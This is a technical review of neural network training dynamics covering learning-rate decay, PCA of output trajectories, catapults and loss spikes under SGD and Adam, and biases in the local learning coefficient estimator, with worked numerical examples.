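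Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, describe the loss surface as a steep valley with a river along the bottom. Their theory splits the loss into a river part, which falls as the weights move downstream, and a hill part, which comes from bouncing between the slopes. For a straight river and a small learning rate η, they prove that the hill part is proportional to η and that progress downstream is proportional to the sum of the learning rates used so far. A larger η therefore moves the weights downstream faster, but it also increases the hill part, which obscures the fall in the river part.

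Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained one run at constant η up to 25 billion tokens, then blended the weights of its checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens in varying proportions. The loss formed a valley, with its lowest point between the two checkpoints. They also forked the run at 20 billion tokens and let η decay over the next 5 billion. Between the start and end of that fork, the loss fell smoothly. So the two constant-η checkpoints sat on opposite slopes of the valley, and the decayed run moved down towards its floor.

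Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated these tests on a 160-million-parameter language model and on an image classifier with only 334,000 parameters. In both, the loss showed the same slow fall followed by a steep one, so the effect is not limited to language or to transformers. The sharpness of both also rose during the decay, as the loosening limit allows. The loss and the sharpness can therefore bend at the same step without the network entering a new stage.

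The shape of the decay also affects the loss curve. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps, then continued it in separate forks, each with a differently shaped decay over the last 6,600 steps. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, closely followed the shape of η in each fork, though the final values differed. They also looked for improvements in the model's internal features during the decay but reached no useful conclusion, so it remains unclear whether decay lets a network learn new patterns.

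The drops from learning-rate decay are small relative to the loss. In *IMU-1* (2026), a study of training small language models, a run with no decay ended at a training loss of 3.188. Decaying over the last 20% of the run gave 3.125, the same as a cosine schedule and 2% lower than no decay. Decaying over the last 10% gave 3.234, worse than no decay, and over the last 30% gave 3.172. All of these figures are multiples of 1/64, which would happen if the software logged the loss in a low-precision format. Rounding and chance may explain much of the uneven pattern.

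Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, fitted loss curves with a formula that contains the sum of the learning rates and a term for how η has fallen. They fitted it to cosine runs and used it to predict warmup-stable-decay runs, and vice versa, with an average error of 0.2–0.8% at three model sizes. No term in the formula represents a new ability. However, 0.8% of a loss of 3.1 is 0.025, about two fifths of the drop in *IMU-1*, so the error could mask a modest extra gain from real learning.

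If decay mostly removes excess loss shared by runs with the same peak η, it should lower their loss curves by similar amounts and preserve their ranking. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compares runs of a 100-million-parameter model with different warmup lengths. Forking the runs into a 5,000-step decay mostly preserved their order. At higher peak learning rates the order sometimes changed in favour of longer warmups, so the shared excess doesn't fully explain the effect of decay. The state of the run when decay starts also matters. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, a decay that began just after a loss spike ended with a validation loss about 0.02 higher.

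### Where a changepoint test puts the boundary

Suppose the imaginary 10,000-step run has an excess loss of 0.06 that changes in exact proportion to η, while the rest of its loss stays constant. Under the warmup-stable-decay schedule, η holds steady until step 8,500 and then falls linearly to zero. A changepoint algorithm that fits one shift in level to checkpoints 100 steps apart would place the shift at about step 9,000, a third of the way into the decay. An algorithm that detects changes in slope would place the change at step 8,500, or about 250 steps later if the loss were first averaged over the previous 500 steps.

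Whether the level algorithm reports a boundary depends on the noise in the measured losses. The cut reduces the sum of squared distances by about 0.014. A common penalty is twice the noise variance times the logarithm of the number of checkpoints. With that penalty, the algorithm reports a boundary whenever the noise in each measured loss has a standard deviation below about 0.04. Evaluating each checkpoint on a large fixed set of text easily keeps the noise below that level, so more precise measurement makes the algorithm more likely to report the artifact as a boundary.

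A step decay produces a sharper signal. In the h = 1 example above, nearly all of the drop that starts at step 8,000 is over by step 8,230, so checkpoints saved every 500 steps would show it as a jump between two consecutive checkpoints.

Cosine decay spreads the same drop in the excess over most of the run, so the location of the bend depends on the analysis. In the imaginary run, the decay lasts from step 500 to step 10,000, and the excess falls fastest at the midpoint, step 5,250. Plotting the excess against the logarithm of the step number moves the steepest point to about step 6,560. Even on a linear axis, the slope stays within 5% of its maximum from step 4,300 to step 6,200, so a little noise or a different smoothing width can move the detected boundary anywhere in that range. In a real run, the network is also learning, usually fast at first and then more slowly, and the sum of the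 two declines can flatten and then steepen again. Hu and colleagues noted a concave stretch of this kind in the training curves of Llama 2, a family of language models trained with a cosine schedule.

### How a training run becomes a curve

Output trajectories seem less affected than the loss, because they track what the network predicts rather than how well it scores. Carroll and colleagues give the fullest description of the method. They trained 24 small transformers on regression problems. Each input is a list of 16 points that share one hidden linear rule, or task, and the network predicts the value at each point from the points before it. The runs started from the same weights and differed in the number of tasks in their training data, from one to infinitely many.

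Every run had 2,203 checkpoints, so the matrix of predictions on the 512 fixed inputs had 52,872 rows. They subtracted the mean of each column before applying PCA. Each component after the first is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The method is called joint trajectory PCA because all runs went into one matrix, so their curves share the same axes.

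The first principal component largely followed the loss on the 512 inputs. The second separated ridge regression, which works for any task, from a specialized method that relies on memorizing the training tasks. To check this, Carroll and colleagues computed the ideal predictions of both methods and placed them in the same plane without using them to fit the PCA. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks, such as 64, first moved towards ridge regression and then turned towards the memorizing solution. The first two components held only 27.5% of the variance, so the plane leaves out most of the variation in the outputs.

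### Changes of speed, jitter and excursions

A schedule event can affect such a curve in three ways, and they leave different traces.

| Effect of the event | One component plotted against the step | Curve in the plane of two components |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs move along the same path at a new speed | slope changes at the event | same shape, different spacing of checkpoints |
| Jitter around the path shrinks | shifts for as long as the jitter takes to shrink | corner where the outputs turn towards the valley floor |
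| Outputs leave the path and come back | spike | hairpin with a sharp tip |

A change of speed is the mildest case. Wen and colleagues found that progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates. Ignoring warmup, a 10,000-step run whose η drops tenfold at step 8,000 covers about 98% of the total distance in the first 8,000 steps and about 2% in the last 2,000. A plot of the first component against the step number therefore bends sharply at step 8,000. Plotting it against the sum of the learning rates removes the bend. The curve in the plane has no corner in either case.

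The PCA can still change slightly, because it weights every checkpoint equally. Checkpoints that bunch together late in a run pull the axes towards the directions in which the outputs varied then. When Carroll and colleagues compared checkpoints at equal intervals with checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, the curves were fairly different.

Jitter also affects the shape of the trajectory. In the example with h = 1 and σ² = 1, the weight's typical distance from the minimum falls from 0.23 to 0.07 when η is cut from 0.1 to 0.01. Because networks are nonlinear, this can shift the average of an output as well as narrow its scatter. For example, an output equal to x² would average 0.053 before the cut and 0.005 after it. If an output were linear in the weight, its average would stay the same and only its scatter would narrow, to about a third. Such shifts occur in many outputs at once, so shrinking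 jitter can bend the trajectory in a direction that has little to do with its earlier course.

Belloni and colleagues found a turn of this kind in the weights. They ran PCA separately on the last fifth of the constant phase and the first fifth of the decay, and the main direction in early decay lay in steeper parts of the loss surface than the main direction just before it. Wen and colleagues found some evidence that outputs shift unevenly. They trained GPT-2 on invented sentences about people's names in different cities, and decay lowered the loss more for cities with a wide mix of names than for cities where nearly everyone shared one, though the correlation was only 0.388. When the decay began, an output trajectory that included both kinds of city would move mainly because of changes in the predictions for cities with mixed names.

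An excursion can distort the principal component axes themselves. If 100 checkpoints are evenly spaced along a straight path of length 1, their squared distances from the mean add up to about 8.5. If the outputs of one checkpoint jump by 3 perpendicular to the path and return by the next checkpoint, that jump adds about 8.9. The excursion then becomes the first principal component, and the course of training becomes the second.

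### Smooth curves from a random walk

PCA can also produce turns from a purely random trajectory. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that when a walk takes independent random steps in a space of many dimensions, its projection on the k-th principal component is proportional to cos(πkt/n) at step t of n. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the smooth figure that two combined oscillations trace.

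In a long random walk, the variance along the k-th principal component is proportional to 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so the first component holds 6/π², or about 61%, of the total variance, and the second about 15%. A high share in the first component therefore does not show that training followed one main direction. Belloni and colleagues found that the first component held at least about 40% of the variance of the weights in both the constant phase and the decay, and concluded that each phase had a main direction, but a pure random walk would give a share higher than 40%.

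The turns in these curves have predictable positions. For a random walk, the second component reaches its lowest point exactly halfway, and plotting it against the first gives a parabola that turns there. In a run of 10,000 steps with evenly spaced checkpoints, the turn would appear at step 5,000. Repeating the PCA on only the first 5,000 steps would move it to step 2,500, whereas a turn that reflects a change in the network should stay in place. The midpoint is only a rough guide, because real training is not a random walk and a changing η deforms the cosines.

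Carroll and colleagues checked the turning points in their curves against an independent measurement, the loss on tasks the networks had not seen. This loss reached its minimum where the second component turned, at step 2,570 for the network with 16 tasks and step 14,700 for the one with 128. Both runs had the same schedule, checkpoint times and length, so these cannot explain the difference in timing.

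## Catapults and loss spikes: causes, course and what they leave behind

A sudden excursion in a network's outputs, like the one that dominated the PCA axes in the earlier example, usually comes with a loss spike. Many spikes begin like the oscillations at the edge of stability, with the weights overshooting because the step is too large for the curvature. In a catapult, the overshoot carries the weights to a flatter part of the loss surface.

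### A catapult with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, its output is their product, and the right output is 1. The loss is

L = (w1·w2 − 1)²/2

The loss is zero wherever w1·w2 = 1, so the valley floor is a curve. The sharpness at any point on the floor is w1² + w2². It is 2 at the flattest point, where both weights are 1, and rises as the weights become unequal. At w1 = 2 and w2 = ½, for example, it is 4.25.

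Let e be the error, w1·w2 − 1. One step of gradient descent changes the weights to

w1_new = w1 − η·e·w2
w2_new = w2 − η·e·w1

The weights start at w1 = 1.6 and w2 = 0.4. With η = 0.95, the limit on curvature is 2/0.95, or 2.11. The product of the weights is 0.64, which is too low, so the first step raises both weights, but by too much, and the product becomes 1.65. The second step lowers both weights, again by too much, and w2 turns negative. The loss is then ten times its starting value.

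| Step | w1 | w2 | Output w1·w2 | Loss | w1² + w2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| End of training | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.01 |

The third step brings the loss close to its minimum, at a point where the curvature is much lower. After a few small oscillations, the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit. Each further step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.95 × 2.01, or about −0.91, so the last part of the descent is slow.

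The updates also show why the curvature falls only when the error e is large. One step multiplies the difference w1² − w2² by 1 − η²e². With a tiny learning rate, that factor is almost exactly 1, so the difference stays at its starting value of 2.4. The weights then settle at a nearby minimum, at about 1.66 and 0.60, where the sharpness is 3.12. In the catapult, e reaches −1.14 at step 2, which makes the factor −0.16, so a single step removes most of the difference.

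Both trained networks output 1, so they compute the same thing, but their sharpness differs by about a third and only one of the runs had a loss spike. A warmup could produce the same sequence midway through a run. If the weights had already settled near 1.66 and 0.60, they would become unstable once η rose above 2/3.12, or about 0.64, and any small remaining error would grow into a spike.

### Catapults in wide networks

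Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, discovered the mechanism. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of n units and no nonlinearity, trained on a single example whose right output is 0. If f is the output and λ the curvature, the exact updates are

f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) · f
λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

If η is below 2/λ, the output shrinks towards 0 and the curvature λ hardly changes. If η is between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output grows at each step while λ falls. The fall is negligible until f² is comparable to n, which takes a number of steps proportional to log n. After that, λ drops quickly to below 2/η, and the loss converges. If η is above 4/λ, both the output and λ grow, and training diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues expected the whole episode to fit into the first 100 steps or so of training a practical network.

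In their experiments, the upper threshold was about 12/λ for ReLU networks, so catapults are possible over a wider range of learning rates than the simple model predicts. A wide image network reached its best test accuracy at learning rates inside the predicted range. All these experiments used a squared-error loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extended the result to two classification losses in linear networks. In that setting, whether a catapult occurs depends on how cleanly the data separate into classes, and training again reaches a flatter minimum after a catapult.

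### Spikes in stochastic gradient descent

A catapult at the start of full-batch training is a single event, whereas a small-batch run can have dozens of spikes at a constant η. *Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that these spikes are catapults too. It tracks the curvature using the tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and column per training example. Each entry is the dot product of two examples' gradients of the output with respect to the weights. For the two-weight network with its single example, the kernel is just the number w1² + w2².

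With small batches, each batch has its own kernel and therefore its own critical learning rate. Zhu and colleagues first trained a network on one example at a time, with the learning rate η above the critical value for only one of the examples. The loss spiked only when that example came up. They then trained a two-layer network on 128 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 32. The loss fell steadily at η = 0.1, which was below every batch's critical rate, and spiked often at η = 0.8. Across three architectures, η exceeded the batch's critical rate at 95–97% of the steps where the loss rose. That percentage covers only those steps, so it does not show how often η exceeds a batch's critical rate without the loss rising.

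The drop in the kernel's norm is stronger evidence. In four architectures, including a small vision transformer, the norm dropped at each spike and otherwise mostly rose or stayed level. Zhu and colleagues also split the loss into the part along the kernel's top direction and the rest. The spikes appeared almost entirely in the top direction, while the rest of the loss kept falling with only small oscillations. The loss can recover so quickly because most of what the network has learned is in directions the spike barely affects.

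Researchers have also caused catapults deliberately by raising η above its current critical value in full-batch training. Each catapult lowered the kernel norm and raised the critical value, so a further increase in η could trigger another. The final learning rate would have made training diverge if used from the start. With a cyclical schedule, which repeatedly raises and lowers η, spikes occurred in the rising phases. The schedule causes these spikes, though it does not fix the exact step at which they occur.

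Catapults may also change what a network learns. Zhu and colleagues measured which input directions the network's output is most sensitive to and compared them with those of the true function that generated the data, with a similarity of 1 meaning a perfect match. On one synthetic task, training with full batches of 2,000 examples gave a similarity of 0.81 and a test loss of 0.74. Batches of 5, which produced more catapults, gave a similarity of 0.95 and a test loss of 0.42, and batches of 50 and 10 gave results in between. Repeated catapults in full-batch training also improved both similarity and test loss. Catapults did not bring these improvements when the true function depended on all input directions rather than a few.

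The results support a real effect on the learned features, but they do not show that the spikes cause it. Smaller batches increase noise as well as the number of catapults, and the full-batch experiments caused catapults by raising the learning rate, which could itself change the features. In a control with a learning rate 20 times lower, batch size made little difference to the test loss, as expected if catapults were responsible. But a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of noise, so noise could explain this result too.

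Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out when noise makes a large spike certain. Their model is a shallow network that trains on one example at a time, with all the right outputs equal to 0. While the output is small, drawing example i multiplies it by 1 − ηλs², where s is the size of that example's input. The logarithm of the output's size is therefore a random walk, and its average change per step is

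G = Σ pᵢ log |1 − ηλsᵢ²|

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing example i. Suppose there are two equally likely examples, and one of them multiplies the output by −1.6. If the other multiplies it by 0.7, one draw of each changes its size by a factor of 1.12. G is positive, and a large spike is almost certain. If the other multiplies it by 0.5, the factor is 0.8 and G is negative. A large spike then needs a lucky series of draws.

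When G is negative but at least one example exceeds its limit, the probability of a large spike falls only as a power of the network's width, roughly (n/η)^(−ϑ/2), where the data determine the exponent ϑ. In one of Gess and Heydecker's examples, the probability is still about 0.25 at a width of 10¹². They also proved that a substantial fall in curvature without a large spike is exponentially unlikely. Two runs with the same schedule but different data order can therefore end with different curvature because only one of them spiked. The proof covers a very simple network, so it helps explain the mechanism but doesn't predict what will happen in real training.

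### Why Adam spikes

Adam can produce spikes on a loss surface whose curvature never changes. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trained a single weight on the loss ½θ². Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, sets the preconditioner, and β₂ determines how much of v survives each step:

v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

where g is the current gradient. As the weight approaches the minimum, g shrinks much faster than v can. From then on v simply decays by a factor of β₂ per step, and the preconditioned curvature rises. When it crosses Adam's limit, the weight starts to swing outwards and the gradients grow. But they are still tiny next to v, so v goes on falling and the instability worsens.

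In Bai and colleagues' run with β₂ = 0.99, the curvature crossed the limit at step 782. The gradients did not become large enough to raise v until step 845. The rise in v then brought the curvature back under the limit, and the loss recovered. When they set β₂ to 0.5 and the momentum setting β₁ to 0.6, v followed the gradients closely and the loss only oscillated. They also proved that lowering η gradually as a power of the step number cannot keep this system stable if β₂ is close enough to 1, so a decaying schedule does not guarantee that spikes will be avoided.

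The same pattern appeared in larger models. A transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven spikes on a synthetic reasoning task. Before each spike, v for the embedding weights decayed by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999. A 187-million-parameter language model also spiked repeatedly at β₂ = 0.999, and less often at lower β₂. Bai and colleagues could not compute the curvature for models much larger than this, and they expect the loss surface and the preconditioner to interact in practice.

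To find where spikes occur, Tang and colleagues varied β₁ and β₂ in six small settings, from modular arithmetic to image classification, with everything else fixed. The boundary between runs with and without spikes was close to a straight line, 1 − β₂ = C(1 − β₁), with spikes on the side where β₂ is larger. For a transformer learning modular division, the fitted boundary is at a β₂ of about 0.73 when β₁ has its usual value of 0.9. The default β₂ of 0.999 and the 0.95 common in language-model training are both well inside the region with spikes.

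A quadratic loss gives a very different boundary, which follows the cube of 1 − β₁. For the same β₁, this puts it at a β₂ of about 0.987, so 0.95 would be safe. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to steep walls about one Adam update away from the minima of confident classifiers, where the loss grew roughly as the tenth power of the distance in most of their settings.

Both studies found that a low enough β₂ suppresses spikes, but they disagree on how spike frequency changes with β₂. Bai and colleagues found fewer spikes as β₂ fell, while Tang and colleagues found that, within the region where spikes occur, they tend to become less frequent as β₂ approaches 1. Bai and colleagues trained a language model on a constant stream of new text, whereas Tang and colleagues trained small networks for a long time at very low loss, so the two studies may have measured different kinds of event.

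### Shrinking weights and rounding errors

Spikes can also come from a slow change that has little to do with learning or with η. One cause is the combination of weight decay and normalization. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights whose scale does not affect a normalized network's outputs, and the curvature along them rises as they shrink. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derived the norm at which such weights become unstable:

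critical norm = √(ηρ/2)

where ρ is the curvature along these weights multiplied by their squared norm, a product that does not change when the weights are rescaled. A fourfold rise in η therefore doubles the critical norm, and a warmup can push a network over the boundary without any change in its weights.

Li and colleagues tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits with increasing weight decay. The loss spiked more as the decay grew in networks with normalization, but not in the same networks without it. The loss of a 187-million-parameter transformer also spiked more as they raised its weight decay from 0 to 0.5 and then 1, both well above the 0.1 common for language models. The weights eventually overshot, as in a catapult, but here the curvature rose because the weights shrank.

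Rounding errors are another cause. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, studied classifiers trained long after they had fitted their training data. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the loss converts the scores into probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score leads all others by more than about 16, its probability rounds to exactly 1. The gradient on its score then becomes zero, while the wrong answers still receive tiny gradients that push their scores down. In exact arithmetic, an upward push on the right answer's score would cancel these. Without it, the scores drift, which makes the average of the last layer's inputs grow exponentially.

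Eventually the lead of some example drops below 16 and its gradient reappears. By then Adam has been dividing by a number close to zero, so the next update is about 40 times larger than usual, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. Liu and colleagues removed the spikes by switching only the loss computation to 64-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic, all 20 of their image-classification runs across four architectures spiked. A fifth architecture, ResNet18, did not spike, apparently because its remaining errors shrank too fast for the drift to build up. These spikes are known as slingshots and often accompany late jumps in test accuracy, which a later section covers.

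This mechanism is unlikely to cause spikes in language-model training. With small batches, some examples always have a nonzero gradient, which keeps Adam's updates at a normal size. An image network trained for a million steps in batches of 256 showed the drift but no spike. In a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, many of them in boilerplate such as "example.org". But computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic made the scores grow faster, whereas it slowed their growth in the image networks.

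### Spikes in large pretraining runs

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, compared four language models at Meta. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no large spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate ones, and the 546-billion-parameter model had many. In the largest run, the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps without intervention. Engineers had to intervene after some spikes, and the published loss curve leaves those out.

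In their explanation, the early layers' gradients became extremely small as training went on. Adam adds a constant ε, here 10⁻⁸, to the denominator of its update, and in four layers of the 546-billion-parameter model the size of the whole gradient was well below that. Ignoring momentum, a weight with a steady gradient of g gets an update proportional to g/(|g| + ε). At g = 10⁻¹⁰ this ratio is 0.01, and at 10⁻⁷ it is 0.91. The early layers therefore barely moved, and because the batches were very large, the gradients in these layers were nearly the same from step to step. Then fitting a rare batch required a change in these layers, and their gradients rose above ε. The updates jumped to almost full size in every weight at once, in a direction nearly unrelated to steepest descent. These updates produced still larger gradients, and the loss rose one step after the early layers' gradients did.

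Molybog and colleagues observed the first and last parts of this sequence directly, but they did not intervene to test the causal chain. Besides being larger, the 546-billion-parameter model used batches of 65,536 sequences, 8 to 32 times as many as the other models, and larger batches make successive gradients more alike. All four runs used a β₂ of 0.95, so lowering β₂ to that value does not prevent spikes at this scale. Molybog and colleagues note that a comparison with plain SGD would be needed to show that Adam is the cause.

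A batch can apparently trigger a loss spike only if the network and the optimizer are in a vulnerable state. Molybog and colleagues recount that the team that trained PaLM, a Google language model, saw dozens of spikes. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200–500 batches, and the spikes did not return. When the team later trained on the skipped batches, these did not cause spikes either, so the bad data that engineers often suspect was not the sole cause. The one-example experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows the same dependence, since the example was harmless until η exceeded its critical rate.

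The cause of spikes in large pretraining runs is still unsettled. Bai and colleagues' preconditioner account and Molybog and colleagues' vanishing-gradient account both begin with gradients becoming too small in some layers, and they may describe the same process. Shrinking weights could also contribute, since large language models use both normalization and weight decay. But the controlled experiments only cover models of up to about 200 million parameters, and the evidence from models with hundreds of billions is observational. Spikes in one run may also have several causes, and engineers can't yet tell from the loss curve which mechanism produced a given spike.

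### What passes and what lasts

The conditions for a spike usually develop before the loss rises. In one of Bai and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer network trained with Adam crossed the limit on preconditioned curvature at epoch 179, but the loss began to rise only at epoch 184, when the active curvature, measured along the gradient, also exceeded the limit. The loss started falling again at epoch 206. Similarly, Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that several Hessian eigenvalues of a small transformer trained with gradient descent were 5–14% above 2/η without divergence.

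Recovery time depends on what has to change before the weights are stable again. A catapult in SGD lasts a few steps, because the overshoot that raises the loss also lowers the curvature. Under Adam, the spike continues until v catches up with the gradients, which took about 60 steps in the one-weight example.

| Quantity | After a typical spike |
|---|---|
| Training loss | returns within a few steps to a few dozen |
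| Error along the steepest direction | returns with the loss |
| Scores and average last-layer inputs, after a rounding spike | return quickly to their level before the build-up |
| Weight norms, after a rounding spike | stay about where they were at the spike |
| Curvature, after a catapult | stays lower, then may slowly rise again |
| Adam's running average v | stays high, then decays at the rate β₂ sets |
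| Sensitivity to the inputs that matter | stays improved in Zhu and colleagues' experiments |

The raised v acts like a learning-rate cut. If a spike raises v a hundredfold, Adam's updates for a given gradient become ten times smaller. At β₂ = 0.999, v then takes thousands of steps to return to its old level, as it does after a tenfold cut in η, but at β₂ = 0.95 it takes only about 90. During that time the weights jitter less, so the excess loss shrinks. In Bai and colleagues' 10-million-parameter transformer, a sharp drop in the loss followed each spike and rise in v. Part of that drop may come from the reduced jitter rather than from something the network learned from the disturbance.

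The test loss shows more directly whether a spike changed what the network can do. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on 1,800 sequences with full batches and found that spikes had four outcomes. In some cases, both the training and test loss resumed declining. In others, a network that had been memorizing its training data had a much lower test loss soon after the spike. Sometimes the training loss recovered but the test loss stopped improving, and sometimes neither recovered. The curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit before spikes of all four kinds, so measuring it at the onset cannot distinguish a harmless spike from one that permanently changes the network.

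In the 546-billion-parameter run, the loss also sometimes levelled off after a spike instead of returning to its earlier value. This happened near step 150,500. Molybog and colleagues suggest that the early layers had changed more in such cases, but they did not test this.

Most spikes are short, so a study that relies on checkpoints will usually miss them. With a checkpoint every 500 steps, a spike that lasts a dozen steps has only about a 2% chance of coinciding with one. The lasting changes are much easier to detect. Sharpness would be lower at one checkpoint than at the one before, although the loss looks normal at both. Only the loss logged at every step would show the spike between them.

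## Why the local learning coefficient moves with the learning rate and with spikes

After a catapult, the sharpness can be lower at the next checkpoint even though the loss looks normal. This should not change the local learning coefficient (LLC), which by definition does not depend on curvature. But researchers use an estimate of the LLC that depends on the curvature, on how far the checkpoint's loss is above the nearby minimum, and on how well a random sampler works. The learning rate η can affect all three.

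### How the estimate works

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the estimator that stage studies use. Starting from the checkpoint's weights w*, a sampler makes noisy updates and visits each nearby setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

Here L is the training loss and n the number of training examples. The factor β acts as an inverse temperature, so a larger nβ makes the sampler prefer low losses more strongly. The constant γ sets the strength of a tether that pulls the sampler back towards w*. The estimate is

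LLC estimate = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

This gives the exponent λ if the checkpoint is at a minimum, the tether is negligible, and the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum is cε^λ. The sampler then visits losses ε above the minimum with density proportional to ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβε). The mean of ε is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, the bowl a² + b² has λ = 1, so at nβ = 100 the sampled losses average 0.01 above the minimum.

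Theory recommends setting β to 1/log n, which makes nβ about 4,600 for 50,000 training examples. Hoogland and colleagues found that a higher temperature worked better and replaced n with the batch size m, which makes nβ equal to m/log m. This is about 22 for their language model, where γ was 100. For their regression model it would be 148, but the sampler settings they list imply that nβ and γ were both about 67.

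Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where theory gives the exact learning coefficient. The estimates matched the theory, both at minima they constructed and at weights found by SGD. But the training data contained almost no noise, so the same weights nearly minimize the loss on every batch, and SGD can converge to them without lowering η. The test does not cover a language model trained at constant η, whose weights continue to fluctuate and keep its loss above the minimum.

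### Curvature enters through the tether

Take a single weight x with the loss ½hx² and a checkpoint at the minimum. The samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so their average loss is ½h/(nβh + γ). The estimate is

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

The true LLC of this valley is ½ for any positive curvature h, but the estimate rises gradually from 0 to ½ as h grows, passing ¼ at h = γ/(nβ). This value of h is 1 for the regression model's settings (nβ = 67) and about 4.6 for the language model's. In a network with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian adds a term of this form to the estimate.

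The steepest directions therefore have little effect on the estimate. For the earlier Hessian, with one eigenvalue of 200 and a thousand of 0.1, sampling with nβ and γ both at 67 gives an estimate of about 46. When warmup lowers the large eigenvalue to 20, the sharpness falls by 90% and the trace by 60%, but the estimate barely changes. If the thousand small eigenvalues doubled to 0.2, the estimate would rise to about 84, although the true LLC would not change.

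In a network that normalizes its signals, a learning-rate change can slowly rescale the weights, which changes many curvatures at once. If the weights doubled, a direction with a curvature of 1 would contribute 0.10 to the estimate instead of 0.25. Because the rescaling is slow, the estimate could keep drifting long after η stops changing.

Lau and colleagues proved that rewriting the weights in a smooth and reversible way does not change the true LLC. They also rescaled two layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude without changing its outputs, and the estimated LLC stayed constant. This required giving the sampler a different step size for each layer, computed by hand to cancel the rescaling. In an ordinary study nobody knows the right correction, and the standard sampler does not include one.

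A catapult can also change the LLC estimate without changing the LLC. In the two-weight network whose output is the product of its weights, the valley floor is a curve, and the LLC is ½ everywhere on it. The run with a tiny learning rate ended at a sharpness of 3.12, and the run with the catapult ended at 2.01. At the regression model's settings, the estimates at these two endpoints would be 0.38 and 0.33.

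If the tether is strong compared with nβh in every direction, the estimate at a minimum becomes nβ/(2γ) times the Hessian trace. The LLC and trace curves would then be the same measurement, so their agreement would mean nothing. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression run, however, the LLC estimate was still rising from about step 20,000 while the trace and the sharpness were falling, so the estimate did contain separate information.

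### Checkpoints above the valley floor

The estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, on the assumption that the checkpoint is at a local minimum. Suppose instead that the loss has a slope g at the checkpoint, so that moving by x changes it by gx + ½hx². The samples still follow a bell curve of the same width, but its centre slides downhill to −nβg/(nβh + γ). The slope then adds a negative term to the estimate:

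−(nβg)² · (½nβh + γ) / (nβh + γ)²

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives the same result for any number of weights. In one direction, a checkpoint with slope g lies g²/(2h) above the floor, and this height is its excess loss. If nβh is much larger than γ, the samples gather around the floor and the extra term is −nβ times the excess loss. With a stronger tether the sampler recovers only part of the excess. If r stands for γ/(nβh + γ), the two terms combine into

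(1 − r) · (½ − (1 + r) · nβ · excess loss)

With nβ and γ at 67, an excess loss of 0.01 is enough to make the estimate negative at every curvature:

| Curvature h | True LLC | Estimate at the floor | Estimate 0.01 above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.21 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.17 |

The estimator in effect compares the sampler's jitter with the optimizer's. In a steep direction, the sampler's jitter raises the loss by 1/(2nβ), or 0.0075 at these settings. If the optimizer's jitter raises it by more, the samples have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, and the direction lowers the estimated LLC.

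A learning-rate decay therefore raises the estimate. In the earlier example with a curvature of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the excess loss is 0.026 at η = 0.1 and 0.0025 at η = 0.01. Averaged over the jitter, the estimate for that direction is −1.07 before the cut and 0.12 after it. This rise of 1.2 is more than twice the most a single weight can add to the true LLC, and it happens while the weight keeps jittering around the same minimum.

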